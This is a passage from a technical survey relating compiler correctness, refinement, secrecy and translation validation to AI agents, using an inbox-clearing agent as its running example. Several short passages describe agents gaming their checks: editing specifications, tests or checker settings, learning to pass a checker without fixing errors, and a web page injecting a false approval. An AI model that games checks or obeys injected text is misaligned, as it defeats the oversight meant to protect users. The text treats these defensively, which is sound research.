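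### Relations that make every compiler correct

Ignoring filters weakens the theorem in one place, but a permissive enough relation leaves it with no content. If s ~ t holds for every s and t, then any trace of K is related to whatever S does, and every compiler is correct. An agent asked to "suggest what to delete" would be correct even if it emptied the mailbox. Under the mappings, τ(P) then contains every low-level trace if P contains at least one trace, and σ(Q) is empty unless Q contains every low-level trace.

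Abate and colleagues give another example. Let s ~ t hold whenever some program can produce s and its compiled version can produce t. If K produces t, then any trace s that S can produce is related to t by definition, so again every compiler is correct. This problem is easier to miss because the definition relates each program's behaviour to that of its own translation, which may look reasonable.

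Someone could accidentally define such a relation for an agent by collecting records of its past runs and counting each run as a way of carrying out the plan it started from. If the agent once planned to wait for approval but deleted four hundred messages instead, the relation would accept that deletion as waiting for approval. The rules for which mail-service calls may carry out each plan step must therefore come from what the user means by that step, independently of what the agent does.

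## Constraints that a correct translation can still break

A correct translation preserves only some of the user's constraints, even if the trace relation matches what the user means. It preserves the approval rule, because a translation that adds no traces cannot add an unapproved deletion. But it may break secrecy, which can depend on traces that the translation is allowed to remove.

### The refinement paradox

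Take a secret bit h, a public bit v, and a specification that requires only that v end up as 0 or 1. If each run is a pair (h, v), the specification permits

T = {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)}.

Someone who reads v learns nothing about h, because each value of v can occur with either value of h. Now a programmer implements the free choice as v := h. The possible runs shrink to

T′ = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}.

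T′ is a subset of T, so this is a valid refinement, and every trace property of the specification still holds. But v now equals the secret, because the refinement removed (0, 1) and (1, 0), the runs that kept the observer uncertain. Checking runs one at a time cannot expose the leak, because the specification permitted both of the remaining runs.

As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts, Jacob showed in 1989 that a valid refinement can lose a specification's information-flow properties, a problem now known as the refinement paradox. The choices that a specification leaves to the implementer can also keep an observer uncertain, so a refinement that settles those choices can remove the uncertainty. McLean later gave the first formal account of security policies as properties of whole sets of traces, which explains why reasoning about one trace at a time fails here.

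The same thing can happen in the inbox. Suppose a technician is investigating why the mailbox loads slowly, and the agent's plan includes the step "show the technician the numbers of any five messages as a sample". The messages are numbered from 1, and the technician cannot open them. This is harmless as long as any five numbers could come up regardless of which messages are medical. But the plan also permits the agent to pick the five lowest-numbered messages that are not medical, which a cautious agent might do to protect the user. If the technician receives 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 and guesses the rule, they know that messages 3 and 6 are medical.

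If a language model picks the sample with the whole inbox in its context, it is hard to establish what its choice depends on. The model might leave every combination possible but pick medical messages less often than others, and a technician who received many samples could notice the difference. The probabilistic definition of secrecy that Garby and colleagues use rules this out, but a definition based only on which traces are possible does not.

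### Secrecy that survives refinement

Clarkson and Schneider identify exactly which hyperproperties ordinary refinement preserves. These are the subset-closed ones, meaning every H for which

if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H.

Every trace property qualifies when written as a hyperproperty. Observational determinism also qualifies, because it only rules out pairs of runs that look the same to outsiders at first and then differ, and removing runs cannot create such a pair.

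A refinement can break generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. In the example, the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require the run (0, 1), which v := h removes. A refinement can also break a limit on the average cost of a clean-up by removing the cheap runs, which can push the average over the limit.

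One repair is therefore to state secrecy as observational determinism from the start. The specification of v then fails the requirement before anyone implements it, because two runs that start alike can end with different values of v. The specification's author has to replace the free choice with a definite rule, such as v := 0. For the sample, the rule could be "messages 1 to 5". It could also be five numbers that a random generator draws before the agent opens the mailbox, with the draw treated as a public input. No refinement of such a step can make the numbers depend on the medical messages.

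A. W. Roscoe, working with J. Woodcock and L. Wulf, proposed a similar test: a system is secure if it appears deterministic to the observer once the secret activity is hidden. Guttman, in *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, explains that this resolves the paradox, but objects that people rarely want complete noninterference. The test can accommodate a trusted intermediary who decides what to pass on, but it does not seem to explain rules about which content may pass. In Guttman's example, a buyer should learn what the president had for breakfast, to restock the larder, but not whom she vetted for a court opening. Similarly, a clinic may learn the user's answer about an appointment, but nothing from another clinic's messages.

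Guttman instead specifies which differences an observer must not be able to detect. In his example, a public health analyst may query a database about certain people, diseases and periods. Changing records unrelated to any permitted query must not change the answers the analyst gets. This allows useful disclosure, but somebody has to decide what each observer may learn.

### Restricting refinement instead

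Other repairs leave choices open in the specification but forbid some ways of making them. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, defines operators that carry out a design decision and adjust it where it would cause a leak. In his example, whose abstract events are given names here, a colleague can see a status report and an absence notice but not the arrival of a medical message. Each event happens at most once, in any order. A designer then decides that the notice may go out only after the report or a medical message. A colleague who receives the notice before any report now knows that a medical message has arrived.

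One of Mantel's operators removes more behaviour than the designer asked for, so the notice always has to wait for the report. The other removes less, so the notice can still go out at the start. Either way, the designer does not get the system they wanted. The designer also has to give an initial proof of secrecy, including a relation between states that the observer cannot tell apart, but does not have to prove secrecy again after every step. With several observers, the operator has to handle all of them together, because a repair for one can interfere with secrecy from another.

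*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) changes the definition of refinement. Each state gets an extra set H, the shadow, containing every value that h could still have as far as the observer can tell. A refinement may produce only values of v and h that the specification allows, and it must leave H at least as large as the specification does. If the observer starts with no information about h, the free choice of v leaves H as {0, 1}. The assignment v := h reduces H to a single value, so it is no longer a valid refinement.

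The cost is that one has to assume a more capable observer. Consider v := h; v := 0, which copies the secret into the public variable and immediately erases it. An observer who reads only the final value learns nothing. But suppose the program continues with v :∈ {0, 1}, which sets v freely. Morgan's ordinary rules then give

(v := h; v := 0); v :∈ {0, 1}

= v := h; (v := 0; v :∈ {0, 1})

= v := h; v :∈ {0, 1}

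⊑ v := h.

The first step regroups the instructions, the next drops an assignment that the following instruction overwrites, and the last uses the freedom to leave v unchanged. The final program reveals h. For these rules to remain valid, the original program must already count as revealing h. Morgan therefore assumes that the observer remembers every intermediate public value and knows which branch the program took.

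This assumption is sensible when an agent puts a diagnosis in a shared folder and deletes it a second later. But it also means that a program counts as leaking if it branches on a medical message and does the same thing in both branches. An agent chooses most of its steps based on what it has read, so the method would probably reject many agents that reveal nothing in practice.

*On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) uses the abstract model to specify what an observer may learn, including secrets that the system discloses on purpose. No refinement may let the observer learn more. This approach suits cases like the clinic's, and it also covers refinements that add variables or side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as running time.

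With this flexibility, two refinements that are each sound may be unsound when one runs after the other, unless they also meet conditions that link the states before and after each part. A refinement may also introduce secrets that have no counterpart in the abstract model, and the method does not protect these automatically. For example, if the plan mentions only messages and approvals, the access token an agent uses to log in to the mailbox would be such a secret.

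### What the lower level reveals

When both levels have the same observable events, ordinary compiler correctness preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties. In *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, Abate and colleagues define noninterference in a form that belongs to this class, so a correct compiler preserves it. The guarantee weakens when the lower level has more to observe.

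Their example adds execution time to the trace. A low-level trace is a pair (s, n), where s is a source trace and n is the time it took, and the trace relation ignores n. Suppose s₁ and s₂ have different secret inputs but look the same to outsiders. A compiled program that always takes 42 units of time for s₁ and 43 for s₂ is correct, but anyone who can measure the time can tell which secret input was used. The theorem guarantees secrecy only from observers who cannot measure time.

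A translation can also remove a security measure. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a function that reads a cryptographic key, uses it and then overwrites it with zero to keep it from remaining in memory. Nothing reads the variable afterwards, so the compiler deletes the overwrite as useless. This optimisation, called dead store elimination, has formal proofs of correctness, and the compiled function still returns the right result. But the key stays in memory, where an attacker who exploits a weakness elsewhere in the program may find it.

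In another example from D'Silva and colleagues, a program loads a secret only after checking that it is running with the right privileges. The compiler moves the load ahead of the check because this is usually faster. In a third example, the programmer gives two branches equal work so that timing does not reveal which one ran, and the compiler simplifies one of them. D'Silva and colleagues attribute the gap to proofs that model the program's state but not the machine's.

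An agent could cause the same problem as dead store elimination. Suppose its plan ends with "delete the working summary of the medical messages". No later step uses the summary, so an agent that drops unnecessary steps may skip the deletion, and another agent may then read the summary during the next task. The plan would still achieve its goal and follow the approval rule.

Logs and error messages cause similar problems. A plan may contain only the step "find out what this message is about", but the agent may carry it out by searching the web for a drug's name, and the search engine records the query. Or an automatic reply may reveal to a sender that the folder "Oncology" is full. A trace relation can rule out particular calls, as with the mail filter, but it cannot rule out the passage of time, because every call takes time.

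Cryptographic programmers try to prevent timing leaks by writing code whose running time does not depend on secrets. *Breaking Bad* (2024) reports 44,604 experiments with eight cryptographic libraries, six processor architectures and many versions of two compilers. The compilers introduced timing leaks into several libraries whose programmers had taken care to avoid them. *FreeSBee* (2026) notes that some compilers provably preserve this protection. With other compilers, checking the source code is useful only under strong assumptions about the compiler. Checking the compiled program avoids those assumptions.

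Checking afterwards that a translation added no leak can be much harder than checking that it is correct. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) prove this for dead store elimination. Checking correctness takes polynomial time, but checking for a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so no efficient general method is known. For programs in general, no algorithm can always decide whether the translation added a leak. Deng and Namjoshi therefore propose an algorithm that removes only the stores it can prove safe to remove, although it keeps some that could also be removed safely. For several other optimisations, they show that security follows from correctness.

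### Linking with other code

Many compiler theorems cover only complete programs, but almost every real program uses libraries that somebody else wrote or compiled. Patterson and Ahmed (2019), in *The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems*, point out that these theorems guarantee nothing once such code is linked in. They order later theorems by the linked code each one permits, from code produced by the same compiler, to code from another compiler for the same language, to code from a different language, and finally to code whose behaviour the source language cannot express. A user of such a theorem has to know which code it permits and what to check about that code. An agent's tools and the other agents it works with probably belong in the last group, since they can do things that the plan cannot describe.

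Robust preservation is a guarantee for programs linked with unknown or hostile code. The code that a partial program is linked with is called its context. A partial program robustly satisfies a property if the whole program satisfies it in every context. A translation robustly preserves a class of properties if, whenever a partial program robustly satisfies a property in that class, its translation does so in every low-level context.

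Garg, Hriţcu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation*, give an equivalent condition for trace properties:

for every P, every low-level context C′ and every trace t of C′[P↓], there is a high-level context C such that C[P] can also produce t.

Every attack on the translated program must therefore have a counterpart at the high level. For hyperproperties, a single C has to account for many traces at once. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, by Abate and colleagues, orders the resulting guarantees by strength, and the table lists the main ones, weakest first. Safety hyperproperties are those whose violations always show up in finitely many unfinished runs.

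| What the translation preserves in every context | What one high-level context must reproduce | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety properties | The beginning of one trace | Confine the context and protect the program's data from tampering |
| All trace properties | One whole trace | The same |
| Safety hyperproperties, including several forms of secrecy | The beginnings of any finite number of traces | Also hide the program's data |
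| Subset-closed hyperproperties | All traces of the attack, possibly with others | The same |
| All hyperproperties | Exactly the traces of the attack | The same, and the translation may not remove traces |
| Relations between several programs | Exactly the traces of the attack on each program | Also hide the program's code |

Each guarantee implies those above it, except that preserving safety hyperproperties does not imply preserving all trace properties.

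A translation can preserve all trace properties and still fail to protect secrecy. Abate and colleagues prove this with a translation that makes private variables readable at the low level. For any single run in which an attacker reads a secret and prints it, some high-level context prints the same value by guessing it, so the translation preserves every trace property. But the same context cannot guess correctly in two runs with different secrets, so the translation does not preserve secrecy.

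Robust safety also requires deciding how to treat the context's own actions. Another agent with access to the mailbox can delete messages itself, and a proof about the first agent cannot rule that out. One solution is to confine the other agent so that it cannot delete anything. The alternative is to record who caused each deletion and guarantee only that the first agent never deletes an unapproved message, even if somebody tries to trick it. The user's instruction, "delete nothing until I say so", calls for the stronger guarantee that no agent deletes a message without approval.

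### Web pages and other agents

An agent's context includes text as well as code. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes how a language model receives the user's request and untrusted text from web pages or tools as one sequence, so each word it produces can depend on both. A web page containing "The user has approved all deletions" can therefore affect the agent's next action, even if the application labels the page as untrusted. The agent keeps the approval rule robustly only if no text on any page can lead to an unapproved deletion.

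Testing alone cannot establish this. *PACE* (2026) models a tool or skill by the behaviour it produces in every context, where the context includes the request, injected text and tool results. An audit cannot cover every context, and an attacker can adapt after each failed attempt. The paper uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it. Proving secrecy by comparing pairs of runs requires an adequate model of both runs, and a tool's code may not show what inputs the agent will choose to give it.

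The two constraints in the inbox request therefore need different protection. The approval rule holds as long as no page or other agent can forge an approval, alter the record of approvals or reach the delete tool by another route. Secrecy also requires control over what the agent passes on. Suppose the inbox agent is allowed to share free times with a scheduling agent, which is allowed to write to colleagues. Each permission looks harmless, but if the inbox agent labels a free slot "after chemotherapy", the scheduling agent may forward the label. *APPA* (2026) warns that content filters and separate rules for each tool do not together provide a guarantee for the whole flow of information.

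Guttman's paper shows that if every route from the mailbox to outsiders passes through a certain set of channels, a limit on what those channels reveal about the mailbox also holds for everyone beyond them. One could then prove the limit for those channels without analysing every agent on the other side. This helps only if there are no other routes, such as a log that outsiders can read.

Garby and colleagues show that a broad guarantee is possible in principle. Their theorem applies to every program in their language for building agents, including agents that write and run code while they work, and it does not require the agent to follow a fixed plan. A practical system would still need a translation from that language that preserves secrecy, along with labels that correctly identify the medical messages.

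Some agents do not need robust preservation. Abate and colleagues distinguish the context, which is part of the running program, from the environment, which only supplies inputs and receives outputs that the trace records. An ordinary correctness theorem covers every possible input. If conventional code carries out a fixed plan and only stores or searches the text of a web page, the page is part of the environment. If the plan keeps the approval rule, a correct translation of it does too, whatever the page contains. If the plan is also deterministic and provably keeps the medical messages secret, the translation keeps them secret as long as the lower level reveals nothing extra. Once a language model reads the page and chooses the next action, the page can influence the agent much as linked code would, and the agent needs robust preservation.

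## Checking each translation instead of trusting the translator

CompCert's theorem covers every program because its proof describes how the compiler works. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, whose output depends on billions of learned parameters and partly on chance. Translation validation avoids the need for one by letting an untrusted translator run, then checking whether each output matches its input. For the inbox, it is enough to check that the script the agent is about to run follows the user's plan, without proving that the model always writes scripts that do.

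### Comparing an output with its source

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed the method in *Translation Validation* (1998). They objected that proving a compiler correct tends to freeze its design, since even a minor revision means redoing the proof. A validator checks the compiler's output regardless of how it was produced, so developers can change the compiler freely.

Pnueli and colleagues' tool has two parts. An analyzer reads the source program and its translation, and either writes a proof that the translation refines the source or produces a counterexample, a run in which the two behave differently. A much simpler program then checks the proof. The analyzer can be complicated and even faulty, because the checker rejects a bad proof. Pnueli and colleagues wanted the checker to be so simple that a person could almost verify it by reading it.

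The tool also needs a rule for when to compare the two programs. In the paper's example, the source program reads a number, counts down to 1 and reads the next number, so the inputs 3 and 5 give 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The source program produces each value in a single step, but the compiled C code takes several, and partway through them some variables hold new values and others old ones. The tool therefore compares the programs only at one line of the C code, where all the variables have been updated. As with sound abstractions, this can miss anything a program does and then undoes between comparisons.

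In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to the GCC compiler. His validator compares the program before and after each of GCC's passes, without help from GCC. It looks for a simulation relation, which is a list of matching points in the two versions, with equations that must hold whenever both versions are at those points.

A simplified version of Necula's example shows how the check works. The original loop computes g·i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stores each result in an array. Multiplication used to be slow, so the optimized loop keeps a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g in each round. The validator needs the equation

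r = g·i + 3

at the start of every round. It holds in the first round, where i = 0 and r = 3. If it holds in one round, it also holds in the next, because i becomes i + 1, r becomes r + g, and

g·(i + 1) + 3 = (g·i + 3) + g = r + g.

Both loops therefore store the same values, provided they also stop after the same number of rounds. The argument holds for any number of rounds and doesn't require running the program.

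GCC and the validator both assume that storing a result in the array never overwrites g. Necula notes that this assumption could be wrong because nothing checks i against the size of the array. A validator can't expose an error in an assumption it shares with the translator.

Necula ran the validator while GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel. Checking a pass took about four times as long as running it. The validator had 10,500 lines of code, roughly as many as a typical GCC pass. When Necula tried it on two programs known to trigger bugs in an older version of GCC, the validator flagged both bugs. It also raised three false alarms on one of the programs, which was only 100 lines long.

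### Why a validator rejects correct translations

A validator may itself contain bugs. Leroy therefore calls a validator verified if it comes with a proof that

Validate(S, K) = true implies S ≈ K, for every S and K,

where S ≈ K means that the compiled code K preserves the meaning of the source program S. Now combine any compiler with such a validator. The combination returns the compiler's output if the validator accepts it, and otherwise reports an error. Whenever the combination returns K, the validator has accepted K, so S ≈ K. That is exactly what Leroy requires of a verified compiler, and the argument uses no facts about the compiler inside.

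Checking each translation saves work only if the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. Leroy describes two CompCert optimizations that are checked this way. One reorders instructions to suit the processor, and the other moves calculations to avoid repeating them.

A validator that accepts no wrong translation has to reject some correct ones. Suppose the source program S prints 1, and its translation K first runs another program Q, which prints nothing, and then prints 1. K behaves like S exactly when Q eventually finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, so no algorithm can tell for every such K whether it is correct.

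In practice, Necula's validator raises a false alarm when the compiler uses a rule of algebra that the validator lacks, or rearranges a loop in a way the validator doesn't recognise. It failed to resolve 0.01% of the conditions it checked for the pass that reorders instructions, but 3.5% for the pass that removes repeated calculations. For some optimizations, it raised a false alarm in about 10% of the compiled functions.

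When the validator raises a false alarm, the agent can still preserve the constraints by writing a simpler script or stopping to ask. But if most alarms are false, people may start overriding the validator, which puts the constraints at risk.

### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code requires only a property, not the source program that translation validation compares against. The code's producer supplies a proof that the code has the property, and whoever runs the code checks the proof first.

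Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed the method so that an operating system's kernel could run code from untrusted users. The kernel publishes a safety policy that sets rules such as which parts of memory the code may read or write. In one of their examples, a user's code may read a tag in a table, but may write to the neighbouring entry only if the tag is not 0.

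The kernel does not take the producer's word for what the proof is about. It calculates from the code itself a logical formula, the verification condition, which is true only if every operation respects the policy. It then checks that the proof supplied with the code proves this formula. The calculation works backwards from the end of the program, as with weakest preconditions, but adds a condition at each dangerous operation. For the inbox, the rules might be

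VC(delete(m); rest) = approved(m) ∧ VC(rest)

VC(if c then A else B) = (c ⇒ VC(A)) ∧ (¬c ⇒ VC(B)).

If a script asks the user about m and deletes m when the answer is yes, its verification condition is essentially "if the answer is yes, m is approved". That follows directly if a "yes" from the user counts as approval under the policy. If a script deletes m before asking, its verification condition is approved(m). Nothing in the script establishes that, so the agent cannot prove it.

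If a producer tampers with the code or the proof, the altered pair passes the check only if the code still respects the policy. Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the person running the code has to trust only the policy and the simple algorithm that checks proofs.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further checks. They said the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. They automated this for their filters but did not expect to be able to automate it for all programs. Inserting an extra check into the code can make a proof easier. An agent could do this by placing "if the user approved m" before every deletion, which would make the proof almost trivial.

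The two methods protect different things.

| | Translation validation | Proof-carrying code |
|---|---|---|
| What the check compares | The output with its source | The output with a stated property |
| What needs an exact meaning | The source, the output and what counts as a match | The output and the property |
| Who looks for the proof | The validator | The producer of the code |
| A constraint that nobody stated | Survives if the source keeps it and it concerns single runs | Has no protection |
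| A source that already breaks the constraint | The check can still succeed | The check fails |

Proof-carrying code probably suits agents better than translation validation in most cases. An agent's plan is usually a few lines of text with no exact meaning, so translation validation has nothing precise to check a script against. But a constraint such as "delete only approved messages" can be exact even if nobody can say exactly what "clear out" means. Translation validation becomes attractive when somebody has approved a detailed plan, because it also checks everything in the plan that nobody thought to list as a constraint. Neither method automatically protects secrecy, because translation validation checks ordinary refinement and proof-carrying code checks a property of single runs.

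### Alive2

The LLVM compiler has about 2.6 million lines of code, far too many to prove correct at present. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead checks LLVM's optimizations one function at a time.

Alive2 translates the original and optimized functions into logical formulas, then uses an automated solver to check whether any input makes the optimized function do something the original does not allow. If the solver finds one, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample. The optimized function must do only what the original allows, a requirement Lopes and Regehr call "refinement" in *Alive2 Part 1*. Refinement, like CompCert's theorem, requires less than equivalence.

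One of the bugs it found involves adding four small numbers, a + b + c + d. LLVM regrouped the sum as (a + c) + (b + d), which is faster because the processor can do both additions in parentheses at once. Suppose the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, and each result has to lie between −128 and 127. Adding from left to right gives 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. But a + c is 200, which is too large. The original code marked its additions as never overflowing, and LLVM wrongly kept that mark on the regrouped additions.

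Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's tests, which LLVM normally passes. It flagged 121 violations of refinement, of which 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 had been fixed by publication. LLVM's tests had missed the bugs because most only look for an expected piece of text in the output.

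Unlike Necula's validator, Alive2 is designed to raise no false alarms, even though it will miss some bugs. It unrolls each loop for a fixed number of rounds, so it misses any error that first appears in a later round. With a limit of 64 rounds, this kind of check would pass an inbox script that asks about the first 64 messages and deletes the rest without asking.

To measure how much Alive2 misses, the researchers tested it on 36 bugs that others had reported. It found 29. It missed five because it assumed that a function call does not change certain variables, one because the program had an infinite loop, and one because the error required about 65,000 loop iterations.

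Alive2 often could not determine whether translations of complete applications were correct. While LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, Alive2 examined about 12,200 pairs of functions. It validated 2,314 of them and found violations in 38. It ran out of time on 2,102, and 7,543 used features that it did not support. Its results also depend on the solver being correct, and the researchers found six bugs in the solver that could have led to wrong answers.

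Some of the disagreements Alive2 exposed were about meaning. LLVM's reference manual was vague about how one instruction treats an undefined value. At least five readings were possible, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, so it compiled real programs incorrectly. No validator could settle which reading was right, so the developers had to agree on one and then correct both the manual and the code. A team validating an agent's scripts should expect to spend time on similar questions, such as whether moving a message to the trash is a deletion.

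### What changes when the translator is a language model

Validation suits language models because it requires no knowledge of the model. If a company replaces the model but keeps the same checker, the guarantee stays the same. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies that use language models for compilation and related tasks, and concludes that any system in which a model changes code directly needs a step that validates the result. The paper notes that letting the model choose only among transformations already known to be valid avoids much of the problem, but prevents it from finding new ones.

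A checker that is right most of the time gives much weaker protection than one that never accepts a wrong output. Suppose a model keeps trying until the checker accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the accepted output is wrong with probability

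(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If the checker never accepts a wrong output (b = 0), no accepted output is wrong, and a weak model only needs more attempts. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 90% of correct outputs (a) and 2% of wrong ones (b). If the model is right half the time, about 2% of accepted outputs are wrong. On a harder task where the model is right 5% of the time, about 30% are wrong. Retrying therefore makes an imperfect checker least reliable on the tasks where people need it most. The attempts are also rarely independent, since a model that receives the checker's feedback may learn to pass the check without fixing the error.

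For b to be 0, the source must have an exact meaning and the model must have no way to influence the checker. Without an exact meaning, there is no fact for the checker to establish. The second condition is harder to meet for an agent than for a compiler, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the specification, the tests or the checker's settings.

### A model that must prove its code

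*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a programming language of the same name from Harvard that meets both conditions for a limited class of programs. A person writes only a specification, and a language model writes the code. First, a conventional program translates the specification into Dafny, an existing language whose verifier checks programs against stated conditions, leaving gaps for the code and the proofs. The model then fills the gaps and runs the verifier, repeating until every proof passes.

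The specification of a function that finds the largest number in a list has two lines: the result is in the list, and every number in the list is at most the result. The model has to prove that its code satisfies them. It also has to prove two facts about the specification itself. Let pre(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) that the specification allows output o for x. Then

if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂,

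and

if pre(x), then q(x, o) for some o.

The first condition, which Henniger and colleagues call the unambiguity constraint, is the more unusual one. It requires the specification to determine the output completely, so the model has no choices about what the program computes. The second condition rules out infeasible specifications, known in the refinement calculus as miracles.

This would have caught the mistake in the first inbox specification, which required only that the approved messages be among the proposed ones. Djinnlang would reject that specification because both "approve nothing" and "approve everything" satisfy it. The author would then have to specify where approvals come from. Removing ambiguity also removes the free choices that make the refinement paradox possible, at least for the program's outputs. But a specification can determine every output and still lack a constraint,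 such as a limit on who else may see the medical messages. Its author can also resolve an ambiguity incorrectly.

Djinnlang takes precautions against a model that cheats. Before each check, it translates the specification again, so edits to the translated copy have no effect. It searches the model's work for commands that make Dafny accept a statement without proof. It also confirms that every statement the model had to prove is still there, word for word. It runs the verifier only after these steps.

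Henniger and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra specifications for a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models proved all 256 required statements. Including one round of optimization, GPT-6 Astra needed 33 minutes and an estimated $47, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 21 hours and $1,026.

The extra time made the code faster. Claude's optimized Sudoku solver took 0.13 seconds on a set of hard puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's first version of the compressor crashed on all three large test files because it ran out of stack memory. The compressor's proof was still valid because it covers which output the program computes, not how much memory or time the program needs. Timing leaks therefore remain possible.

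A Djinnlang specification can list actions in order, such as asking about a message and then deleting it if the answer is yes, and the verifier guarantees that the program performs them in that order. But it cannot yet state a rule about the whole trace. The researchers want to add such rules, such as "no network traffic occurs after the credential is read". For now, a user would have to specify the complete procedure and make sure that it keeps the constraint. The language also cannot describe programs that run at the same time, such as an agent and the user's phone both changing the inbox.

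### Tests and judgments in place of proofs

Most systems that let a model rewrite programs check the result with tests. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes ACCLAIM, a system developed at Amazon that makes C programs faster. A guiding model chooses between LLVM's ordinary passes and other models that rewrite the program as C, LLVM's internal code or assembly.

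At the start, another model reads the original program and writes a script that generates test inputs. Ten test unusual cases and five are large. ACCLAIM accepts a rewritten program if it gives the same outputs as the original on all 15. The expected outputs come from running the original program, not from a model, but the model's script does determine what is tested.

On a sample of 100 programs, ACCLAIM's results ran 1.25 times as fast on average as those of LLVM's compiler at a high optimization setting. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, only 51.4% of the individual rewrites passed the tests. Newer models would probably do better, but the tests would still show only that the outputs agree on 15 inputs. If a rewritten program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 15 random inputs will all miss the error 86% of the time. Well-chosen inputs improve the odds of catching it by an unknown amount. For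 the rewrites of LLVM's internal code, one could add a check with Alive2, which takes any two versions of a function as input, no matter who wrote them.

An agent's instructions are often in ordinary language, so a translation of them can't be proved correct or tested against the original. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a tool called ARTIC to translate written procedures into a more structured form. Each step lists the intermediate results it reads and writes, and conventional code determines which step comes next. In their main example, a patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or a recent emergency. An agent that reads the whole procedure may mistake this "or" for an "and", but in the translated version, code applies the rule.

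A model does the translation, and ARTIC checks it in three ways:

1. Conventional code checks the form, for instance that every result a step reads is available on every path leading to that step.
2. A model checks the meaning piece by piece. If the translation splits one instruction into two steps, the model judges whether the result passed between them makes sense in the original, then judges each half.
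3. A model invents test cases and works through each one twice, once with the original text and once with the translation. ARTIC compares the outcomes.

The third check found a distorted constraint in one translation. The original procedure accepted referrals only from certain people, but the translation checked only whether a referral existed. The two versions gave different outcomes for a test case with a referral from someone else.

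Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 procedures, including medical referrals and customer service. It raised the share of correctly handled cases by 28 percentage points compared with agents that followed the original text. Without the model's checks on meaning, the share was 16 points lower. On the medical referral procedure, agents were also more consistent with the translated version. They handled about 72% of cases correctly in all ten attempts, compared with 16% with the original text.

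These methods improve reliability but don't guarantee it. Xu and colleagues plausibly argue that judging a small piece of a translation is easier than producing the whole. But if the translating model and the judging model misread a sentence in the same way, the check misses the error. Within each step, a model also still works from written instructions, which it can ignore.

The table ranks the four systems by how much one learns when a check succeeds.

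| System | What it starts from | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Djinnlang | A formal, unambiguous specification | The program gives the specified output for every permitted input, if it does not run out of resources |
| Alive2 | A function in LLVM's internal language | The solver found no violation for any input it modelled, within a fixed number of loop rounds |
| ACCLAIM | A working C program | The outputs agree on 15 inputs |
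| ARTIC | A procedure in ordinary language | The steps fit together, and a model found no difference in meaning |

The ranking is nearly reversed when the systems are compared by how close each one's input is to the user's own words. ARTIC could take the inbox request as it stands, while Djinnlang's stronger guarantee applies only after somebody has turned the request into a specification.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

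Producing proofs was the main obstacle to proof-carrying code in 1996, but it is getting easier. Henniger and colleagues also wrote Djinnlang's own translator in Djinnlang, which required proofs of 2,106 statements. GPT-6 Astra proved all of them over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. The proofs run to 31,823 lines, about as many as in CompCert, which took three person-years. The two were not equally difficult, because Dafny finds many small steps automatically and Leroy's proofs had to spell out more. Even so, proofs on this scale used to be affordable only for a few critical programs.

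Writing a new proof is still impractical for a quick job like clearing an inbox, but an agent wouldn't need one for every request. Somebody could prove once that a general tool for deleting messages asks before deleting anything, and let every agent use it. When the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it can also be hard to tell whether the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is too hard, or the model is too weak. Henniger and colleagues did not have this problem with any of their four programs.

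As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. While the researchers were still drafting the one for their translator, the model's failure to prove four statements revealed mistakes in the draft. A consistent and complete specification that describes the wrong behavior causes no such failure. Henniger and colleagues advise specification writers to state the same requirement in several ways, so that a slip in one version contradicts another. This does not catch a misunderstanding that the writer repeats in every version. A language model also wrote the specifications for the three test programs, and the researchers had to check those themselves.

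## Turning words into a specification

A proof about an agent's code is only as reliable as the specification it starts from. Usually the only source for the specification is a few sentences of ordinary language, which a person or a language model turns into exact conditions, as the procedure F does in RefineAct. No theorem guarantees that this step preserves constraints, and there is a short argument that none could.

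### The case against a theorem

The argument runs as follows:

1. A theorem that a translation preserves meaning compares two exact meanings, that of the source and that of the result.
2. An ordinary request has no exact meaning that everyone agrees on.
3. Therefore no proof can show that a specification captures the request.

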